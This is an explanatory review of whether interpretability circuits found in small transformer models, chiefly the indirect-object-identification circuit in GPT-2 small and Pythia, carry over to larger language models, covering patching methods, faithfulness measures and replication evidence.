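# Whether circuit analyses of small models transfer to large language models

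## What a circuit is and what it means for one to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers break a network into parts and try to describe, in steps a person can follow, what each part contributes. Much of their work concerns language models, which predict what comes next in a text. When researchers can trace one ability of such a model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, to a subset of its parts and the connections between them, they call that subset a circuit.

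Small models are easier to study because a search can quickly test every part in turn, but the models that people want to understand and check for dangerous behaviour are large. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) warns that if circuits do not recur from one model to the next, researchers will have to analyse every model separately on every task.

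Size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A small model has up to about 2 billion parameters, a mid-size model about 2 to 20 billion, and a large model tens of billions or more. Direct evidence from large models is scarce. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most circuit discovery still stops at around 8 billion parameters.

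### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has some hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In symbols, for one token at layer l,

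h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its MLP layer. Heads and MLP layers are the components from which most circuits are built.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It first computes a weight for each token up to the current position, and researchers say it "attends to" the tokens with high weights. It then extracts some of the information in the residual stream at those positions and adds a weighted sum of it to the stream at the current position. Researchers can examine where a head attends separately from what it copies. Much of the field's early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

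A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer moves no information between tokens. It takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers have had more difficulty with MLP layers than with attention heads. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues searched for their circuit among the attention heads of GPT-2 small and let the MLP layers run as usual, although removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. A circuit made up only of heads therefore still relies on much of the model outside it.

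After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A natural measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the logit difference equals the log-odds of one name over the other. A difference of 3.56 therefore corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

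The probability of "Mary" averaged only 49% over the same sentences, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for preferring the logit difference to the probability. The logit difference ignores components that raise both names equally, which presumably have more to do with expecting a name at all than with choosing between the two. It also adds up the way the residual stream does, whereas raising a logit by 2 can increase a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logit difference can still mislead, because it also rises when a change only lowers the logit of the wrong name. They therefore advise checking the two logits individually.

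### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out which components a task depends on by interfering with them. The blunter method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see how far the model's score falls. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. But later components may depend on the average value of that output, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition of a name. Rai and colleagues point out that an average can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if its outputs all lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre.

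Activation patching overwrites a component's output with the output the same component gave on a different prompt. The choice of that prompt determines what the experiment measures. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that process the landmark. Patching with activations from the Italian version of the original prompt picks out the components that track the language, and may not affect those that recall the fact.

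*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. For IOI, the clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) also uses this corrupted prompt. The logit difference is "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

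| Run | Logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3 | 100% |
| Corrupted prompt | −3 | 0% |
| Corrupted prompt, one head's output copied from the clean run | −1.5 | 25% |

Patching the head moved the logit difference from −3 to −1.5, a gain of 1.5 out of a possible 6:

(−1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1.5 / 6 = 25%

After the patch, the model still prefers "John", but the odds fall from 20:1 to about 4.5:1. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have recorded no effect and dropped the head from the list.

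Such shares need not add up to 100% across heads. A late component that receives everything relevant from earlier ones can restore the whole score on its own, so adding the earlier components' shares counts the same work twice. The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, and a test for necessity alone will miss both. If the job requires both heads, restoring one changes nothing, and a test for sufficiency will miss them.

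Patching a component affects everything downstream of it, so it reveals little about the connections between components. To study these connections, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which sends the substituted output only to a chosen target, such as one later head. Repeating this for many pairs of components gives the edges of the circuit as well as its nodes.

Such choices can change the results considerably. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers involved in recalling facts in GPT-2 XL, a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the effect peaked two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in another subject. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching one head at a time and measuring the logit difference found only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the name to the output. Two circuits found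 by different procedures may therefore differ even if the models do not.

### How well a circuit accounts for the model

Having picked out a candidate circuit, a researcher has to check that it does the job without the rest of the model. The usual measure is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

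Here m is the score on the task, usually the logit difference; M is the full model; C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated or corrupted; and ∅ is the model with every component ablated or corrupted. A value of 0 means that the circuit scores no better than ∅, and a value of 1 means that it matches the full model's score.

In the invented example, the full model scores 3 and the fully corrupted one scores −3. Suppose a circuit of a few dozen heads scores 2.4 while everything else carries corrupted activations. Then f = (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 5.4 / 6, so the circuit is 90% faithful. This figure depends a good deal on the baseline. With ablation to an average, the empty circuit might score about 0, since no information would remain about which name appeared twice, and the same 2.4 would give a faithfulness of 80%.

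Researchers apply different standards of faithfulness. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance while using no more than 5% of its connections. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and take the area under the resulting curve, which avoids a single cut-off. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out will outscore the full model.

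A circuit can be highly faithful and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit of 26 heads contained everything the model uses for the task, and it failed the hardest test. So the account that might transfer to larger models is incomplete even for GPT-2 small.

### Three things that can transfer

Researchers who report that a circuit transfers may have any of three things in mind.

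A circuit can transfer in the sense that both models use the same algorithm, meaning they go through the same steps. For IOI, Wang and colleagues say the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. A larger model could carry out these steps with quite different parts.

One kind of transfer is for the same motifs to appear in both small and large models. A motif is a recurring type of component, or a small arrangement of components, that researchers recognise by its behaviour wherever it sits. Elhage and colleagues began with two-layer models because they hoped to find simple patterns that would help with bigger ones. Two models can share a motif and still use it differently. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, worked against the right answer in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Tigges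 and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia, a family of models built for research, because there they mostly lower the score of the wrong name.

In the strictest sense, a circuit transfers if each component of the small model's circuit, such as an attention head, corresponds to a particular component in the large model, and the connections between components correspond as well.

A shared algorithm gives a researcher a hypothesis to test in the large model, and a shared motif gives a type of head to look for, but only a correspondence between specific components would remove the need to search. Tigges and colleagues make their claim about the algorithm. In Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found much the same IOI algorithm, but the heads that carried it out changed, even within a single model during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head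 6 of layer 4 copied names for part of training, then abruptly stopped, and other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues tested simple tasks in one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) draws finer distinctions, under which components in two models may correspond in function, in when they develop during training, in position, in how they interact with other components, or in weight structure. He tested attention heads that attend to the previous token. Across models, these heads developed on very consistent schedules, but their positions were much less consistent.

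### Why head numbers do not match

A head's number within its layer carries no information, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do the same job in a larger model. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that the model adds up their outputs. One could therefore shuffle the heads in a layer, each with its own weights, and the model would compute the same thing. Which head ends up with which job depends on the random values from which training starts.

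Models of different sizes also have different numbers of parts. Shao and colleagues count 528 components (heads plus MLP layers) in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, 700 in the 3-billion one and 1,056 in the 8-billion one. The 3-billion model has more layers than the 1-billion model but fewer heads in each (24 against 32), so their components cannot be paired one to one.

Shao and colleagues tested whether components can be matched by relative depth, so that one halfway up the small model corresponds to one halfway up the large model. They used circuits in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to predict circuits in the 3-billion-parameter one on six tasks, and scored the predictions by the area under the faithfulness curve. Matching by depth scored 0.25 on every task, the same as a random mapping. A mapping trained on other tasks scored between 0.31 and 0.51 on a new task. So some correspondence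 exists, but finding it requires training on the larger model.

The correspondence seems to weaken as the gap in size grows, though the percentages can mislead. On multiple-choice questions, circuits mapped from the 1-billion model reached 103% of the score of circuits found directly in the 3-billion model, but only 50% in the 8-billion model. The mapped circuits scored about the same in both models, 0.48 and 0.51, while the directly found circuits scored 0.47 and 1.02. The 103% is therefore high largely because direct search did poorly in the 3-billion model. In another family, Qwen-2.5, the mapped circuits reached only about 30% of the direct score, not far above a random mapping. All of these targets are small or mid-size models.

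For these reasons researchers usually match heads by what they do, which can be tested in a model of any size. Wang and colleagues, for example, measured how often a head attending to a name puts that name among its five highest-scoring outputs. Their name-copying heads did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

However, small and large models usually differ in more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), a comparison of six models, reports that circuits concentrate in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. In models of comparable size with conventional attention, the circuits were more spread out. A difference between the circuits of an old small model and a new large one may therefore reflect attention design as much as parameter count.

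### The test cases and the three views

A comparison across sizes needs a task that both models can do, which rules out a great deal. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions, and no additions at all. They add that so weak a model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones. Three cases have been within reach of small models and have drawn most of the attention:

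- *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.
- *Indirect object identification* is the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary with the right name.
- *Factual recall* is the completion of prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" with a fact from training.

There are three views on what these cases imply for large models. The first is that circuits transfer, meaning that a large model solves the same task with the same algorithm and the same kinds of heads, though perhaps more of them. The second is that only general patterns transfer, so researchers can expect familiar motifs in a large model but must work out afresh how it combines them. The third is that large models have important mechanisms of their own, which an account drawn from small models will miss, however accurate it is about those small models.

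## The case that small-model circuits carry over

The argument for transfer starts with training. Language models of every size learn to predict the next token from much the same kinds of text, so they repeatedly face the same small problems. For example, a name from earlier in a sentence is likely to come up again, a plural subject needs a plural verb, and a war ends after it begins. Handling these regularities improves a model's predictions whatever its size.

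The design of the transformer then narrows the range of solutions. Only attention heads move information between tokens. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to get "Mary" from the fourth word to the last position, so some head has to attend to a name and copy it. For that head to favour "Mary", its attention has to depend on "John" occurring twice. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so this information first becomes available at the second "John", where other heads have to detect the repetition and pass it on. Seen this way, the circuit follows almost directly from the task and the architecture, and one would expect it in any transformer that does the task well. The task and architecture don't quite force this circuit, though, because a model could also copy both names to the end and then lower the score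 of the one that occurred more often.

Tigges and colleagues add a reason to expect small and large models to learn skills on the same timetable. They connect their results to the quantization model of neural scaling, the hypothesis that models learn skills in order of how often predicting the training text requires them. If that is right, models of every size learn common skills first, and a large model has a small model's skills plus some rarer ones.

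If small-model circuits carry over, a larger model should contain the same classes of heads, connected in the same order, and interfering with one class should affect the next as it does in the small model. IOI is the best task for checking this because researchers have described each class of head in the GPT-2 small circuit.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that directly changed the logits, then for the heads that influenced those, and so on. The circuit is easier to follow from input to output. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers both numbered from zero.

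| Class | Heads in GPT-2 small | Where it acts | Where it mainly attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
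| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

At "and", the previous-token heads attend one step back and record in the residual stream that the token before was "John".

Two classes of heads detect the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "and", because the record left there matches the current token. An induction head would normally raise the score of "and" as the next word, since "and" followed "John" last time. In this circuit, its output instead indicates the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this positional information.

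At "to", the last position, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output changes the name-mover heads' queries. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to, and it attends more to positions whose keys better match the query. The changed queries match "John" less well, so the name-mover heads attend to it less.

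The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59, and copy it to the output. The negative name-mover heads attend to the name in the same way but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident in its prediction, which would limit the penalty in training when the prediction is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information: which name to avoid (the token signal) and which position to avoid (the position signal). To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences, in which the names, their positions or both had changed. A simple sum described the results with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

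logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name's place. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for that of an unrelated name and −1 for that of the other name. With random names in the same places, the formula predicts 2.31, and the measured value was 2.45. With both signals inverted, it predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position therefore affects the model's preference more than the name itself does. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the positions in their output produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names produced less than 8%.

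Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name-mover heads by accident. They ablated all three name-mover heads and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

The full circuit of 26 heads reaches 87% of the model's logit difference. A 13-head version, which omits the backup and negative heads and keeps only two duplicate-token and two induction heads, gets even closer to the model's score. Faithfulness alone is therefore not enough to determine which heads belong in a circuit, including the 26-head one. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect that circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left the logit differences of the two up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference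 of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of this account. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of "John" instead made errors slightly rarer (0.4%), so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

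### The same circuit in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues drew cautious conclusions from a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model in the family, which has about 345 million parameters in 24 layers of 16 heads. A few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the path patching on 1,000 IOI sentences. They report that every component of the original circuit is active in the larger model, in the same order. Duplicate-token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3 detect the repeated name and feed three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. The inhibition heads steer a larger group of mover heads, the most important of which are in layers 14 to 19.

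They found one clear difference, which is that GPT-2 medium has a single important negative mover head, 19.1, and it helps the model answer correctly. The head attends to the second mention of the subject, "John" in our sentence, and lowers that name's score without lowering the score for "Mary". It had the largest effect on the logit difference of any head in the model, and it receives its signals from a mostly different set of heads than the ordinary movers do.

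Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was specific to this type of sentence, using a second task called Coloured Objects. After one solved example, the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The two tasks have little in common as language, but both require the model to copy one item from a short list. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, while random guessing among the three would give 33%.

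The circuit for Coloured Objects also begins with duplicate-token and induction heads, which here detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and ends with mover heads that copy a colour. In the middle step, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in question and direct the movers towards the right answer, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI direct them away from the wrong one. Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both.

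Merullo and colleagues picked this task because it looked similar to IOI, so some overlap was expected. They also compared IOI with two tasks that looked less similar. The circuit for completing a date range with a later year shared 3 of its 18 components with IOI, and the circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of 16. So not every pair of tasks shows high overlap. However, the researchers used their judgement to set the threshold for counting a head as part of a circuit, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

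Merullo and colleagues next used the IOI circuit to correct errors on Coloured Objects. The inhibition heads and the negative mover head were active on that task but helped little, because the inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours and the negative mover head gave the colours very little attention. They forced these four heads to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours.

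| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Coloured Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters supplied the answer by choosing which colours the heads should attend to. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to help. The stronger evidence comes from the mover heads, which the experimenters did not alter. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues observed this in a larger model than the one in which Wang and colleagues had found the circuit, and on a task that had not been used to find it.

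They also took a preliminary look at the two largest GPT-2 models, with about 760 million and 1.5 billion parameters, tracing only the last step, from heads to output. In the smaller of the two, five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also among the ten most important for Coloured Objects. In the larger, none were, but five of its top ten IOI heads behaved the same way on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Larger models have more heads that could do a given job, so two tasks are less likely to rely on the same ones. The types of head carried over to these models better than the overlap in particular heads did. They did not check whether the earlier steps were also present at these sizes.

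### Pythia models through training

The GPT-2 results compare finished models, but Tigges and colleagues also followed circuits through training, using the Pythia family. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same data in the same order and saved 154 snapshots of each over 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues measured task performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but they searched for circuits only up to 2.8 billion because searching larger models required too much computation.

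They used four tasks that other researchers had already studied:

- IOI, with 70 sentences about two names.
- Gendered Pronoun, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he".
- Greater-Than, where a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" should end in a year after 32.
- Subject-Verb Agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are" and not "is".

Patching every connection in every snapshot would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is roughly

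score(u → v) ≈ (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · g(v)

where g(v) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as v's input changes. The method averages g(v) over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. It takes a fixed number of passes through the model to score all the connections, however many there are. Tigges and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring connections until the circuit met their standard of 80% of the model's performance. The method is less accurate than patching each connection, so they used path patching to check that the expected types of heads were there.

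Abilities appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and the ability to do IOI appeared at the same time or just after. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On IOI, the fastest learners had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at a pace closer to that of the 160-million model. All but the smallest model ended with about the same performance. The similar timing fits the idea that the training text determines when abilities appear, but these models were all trained on the same text in the same order, unlike models from different companies.

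The individual heads were less stable. Head 4.6 of the 160-million-parameter model copied names only from about 4 billion to about 30 billion tokens into training. The same model's main successor head, 5.9, raised the score of "12" after "11" and supported Greater-Than. It lost that function late in training just as head 11.0 was gaining it, but the model's performance did not fall. Circuits in larger models changed less from one training snapshot to the next.

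Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the IOI circuit to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. Each score is the effect of the heads named in the account divided by the effect of all the heads that could act at that step.

| Step | Heads that the account names | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that write the answer to the output | Name-mover and copy-suppression | Above 70% |
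| Heads that steer the name-movers | S-inhibition | Generally above 50% |
| Heads that feed the S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token | Generally above 50% |

The scores cover models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They include every snapshot after the circuit had formed in the smallest model, and about a third of those snapshots in the others. The scores stayed fairly level, with no sudden shift when heads changed roles. This is the best evidence so far that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out.

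A score of 50% means that heads of the expected types account for half the effect at that step, so up to half could come from heads that the description of the algorithm leaves out. The tests for belonging to a type were also lenient. To count as a name-mover, a head needed to score only above 10% on Wang and colleagues' test of name-copying, whereas the name-movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. At the earliest step, a head qualified if it had above-average induction or duplicate-token scores, and Tigges and colleagues then looked at its attention pattern. A head also had to affect the task to count, which rules out most accidental matches. The scores therefore show that the broad outline of the algorithm is present in each model, though not that the outline is complete.

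The evidence is much stronger for IOI than for the other three tasks. Tigges and colleagues checked the Greater-Than circuit only briefly. For Gendered Pronoun and Subject-Verb Agreement, which rely mainly on MLP layers, they confirmed this in Pythia but did not work out the steps of the computation. All four tasks are easy enough for small models to do, and the models share one design and one set of training data.

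Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of circuit components was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and Subject-Verb Agreement, and 0.6 for Gendered Pronoun. Pythia has only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so only the Greater-Than figure would pass on its own. Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads sharing the same roles, so someone reusing a small model's circuit may find the same roles in a larger model, filled by more heads.

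### Where the circuits differ

The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, although the larger Pythia models do. This affects how strictly one can claim that the circuit carries over. The algorithm still works without these heads because induction heads can supply the same information about the repeated name. Size alone probably does not explain the missing heads, since GPT-2 small is slightly smaller and has both duplicate-token and induction heads.

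The heads that lower the score of a name differ more between models, since they hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. In Pythia, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the more repeated name, which is the wrong one. GPT-2 medium's negative mover also lowers the score of the wrong name, so the difference is not simply between the two model families. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may be able to control their negative heads separately from their ordinary movers. The Pythia results make that less likely, because copy-suppression heads already help in the 160-million-parameter model.

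A researcher who knew only the GPT-2 small circuit might ablate the negative heads in another model, expecting it to do better at IOI. In GPT-2 medium, that would remove the head with the largest effect on the right answer. GPT-2 medium does have such a head, as the researcher expected, but it plays a different role in the task than it does in GPT-2 small.

### Circuits after further training

Most models in use are trained further after pretraining, so a circuit also has to persist through that training. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 passes through the data and searched for the circuit again at several points. The model's mean logit difference rose from 3.56 to 11.56 after three passes and to 26.83 after 100. They found no new kinds of mechanism. The existing heads performed their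 functions more strongly, and additional heads took on the same functions. Head 10.10, a backup name-mover in the original model, became an ordinary name-mover, and its direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name-movers, which work against the task, also grew stronger.

Chhabra and colleagues also tried to break the circuit. In one set of training sentences, they replaced the right name at the end with a random one that had not occurred before. The model's name-mover heads lost their ability to copy, and the model did not develop a separate mechanism to block the right answer. When they retrained damaged models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms came back after a few passes.

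These results suggest that training tends to adjust an existing circuit before it builds a new one. But the model was trained on the same task that the circuit performs, and it was the smallest in its family. Chhabra and colleagues were following up work by Prakash and colleagues on mid-size models with 7 billion parameters. In those models, additional training on code, mathematics and instructions also appeared to strengthen the existing mechanism for entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where in a described scene.

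### Evidence from Llama, Gemma and Qwen

GPT-2 and Pythia are old, and researchers now mostly work with openly available families such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Replicating the IOI circuit in these families would be a much better test of this view, but as of late 2026 no published study seems to have examined the seven classes of heads one by one in any of them. *Architecture, Not Scale* includes IOI in Qwen2.5 models in its comparison, but it studies how concentrated the circuits are.

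Much of the recent work on IOI again uses GPT-2 small. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most replicated task in the field. Its developers tested six circuit-finding algorithms by comparing the heads they found with those Wang and colleagues had listed. They used GPT-2 small because the original circuit was found there and it was the only size at which all six algorithms fitted comfortably into memory. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports recovering the circuit in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, with the same three name-movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, accounting for most of the effect. It labels head 10.7 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classed it as negative. The confusion is understandable, because Wang and colleagues found that 10.7 begins to favour the right name once the name-movers are removed.

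Such studies confirm that the original finding is reproducible, but they don't show whether it holds in other models. Even in this one model, reported success on IOI ranges from 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) to 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues, who checked only which of the two names scored higher. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same scoring method as well as the same sentences.

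For the newer families, there is only indirect evidence from other tasks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching on Gemma-2-2B because patching a 70-billion-parameter Llama model required too much computation. One of the circuits it describes outperformed the full model, from which the paper infers that some heads outside the circuit lower the score of the right answer. It compares these heads to the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small. This evidence covers only one class of head in one newer model.

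*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes earlier work on Gemma 2B in which a single circuit handled subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. We would expect this if the underlying problem shapes the solution more than the particular words do, but the work compared two languages in one model rather than two models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the broadest replication across model families. The researchers first found a circuit in Qwen2.5 models that predicts sequences whose rules depend on a hidden context. Its "context-matching" heads carry information about which context applies, and induction heads use this information to make better predictions as the sequence goes on. The researchers then found both types of heads in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B.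 They also ablated the context-matching heads, with random heads as a control, to test whether the induction heads depended on them, and report that the Qwen results generally reproduced with "striking levels of consistency". So at least one circuit of interacting heads recurs across four families from different developers. The three replications all used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, so they are good evidence that a circuit can carry over between families, but not that it carries over to much larger models.

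## The case that only general patterns carry over

On the middle view, even if the outline of a circuit recurs from model to model, a researcher who knows that outline still has to find out nearly everything specific about the next model: which heads fill the familiar roles, how many of them share a role, how the model combines them on a given task, and whether it solves the task by the same method at all.

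Much of the evidence for full transfer is also consistent with this view. Tigges and colleagues found the outline of the IOI circuit throughout the Pythia models they examined, but individual heads swapped roles, and up to half of the effect at some steps came from heads outside the outline. The two views differ mainly on how much of a circuit the outline covers, so it helps to distinguish the ways two circuits can be alike.

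### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study one model and want to draw conclusions about others, but they rarely say which others, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. A model's architecture, its training data and the random values from which training starts could each affect which circuits form. The table uses previous-token heads to illustrate his five kinds of correspondence.

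| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that do the same job, wherever they sit | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Position | Components in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | The heads sit about halfway up both models |
| Development | Components that form at the same point in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both |
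| Relations | Components that interact with others in the same way | The heads feed induction heads in a later layer in both |
| Configuration | Components with the same geometric structure in their weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Two components must at least have the same function to count as the same component in any useful sense. The other four criteria are optional, but each match strengthens the case that two circuits are the same.

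Trott credits induction heads with four of the five items on this list, all but configuration. He suggests this is because they work on tokens and repetition, which are the material the model works with rather than a category people brought to it, and because they directly help predict the next token. If he is right, transfer should be most reliable for simple operations that are useful in almost any text, such as induction, and less reliable for a circuit of several steps that serves one narrow task.

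### When heads form and where

Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on previous-token heads. He used four sizes of Pythia (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and nine training runs of each size, which started from different random values. At 16 points in training, he ran the models on ten English stories and scored every head by the average share of attention that a token gave to the token just before it:

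R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

Strong previous-token heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs accounted for 95% of the variance in the score of the strongest head. Trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The similar time of emergence is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. Heads in larger models formed slightly earlier, sharpened a little faster and reached slightly higher scores.

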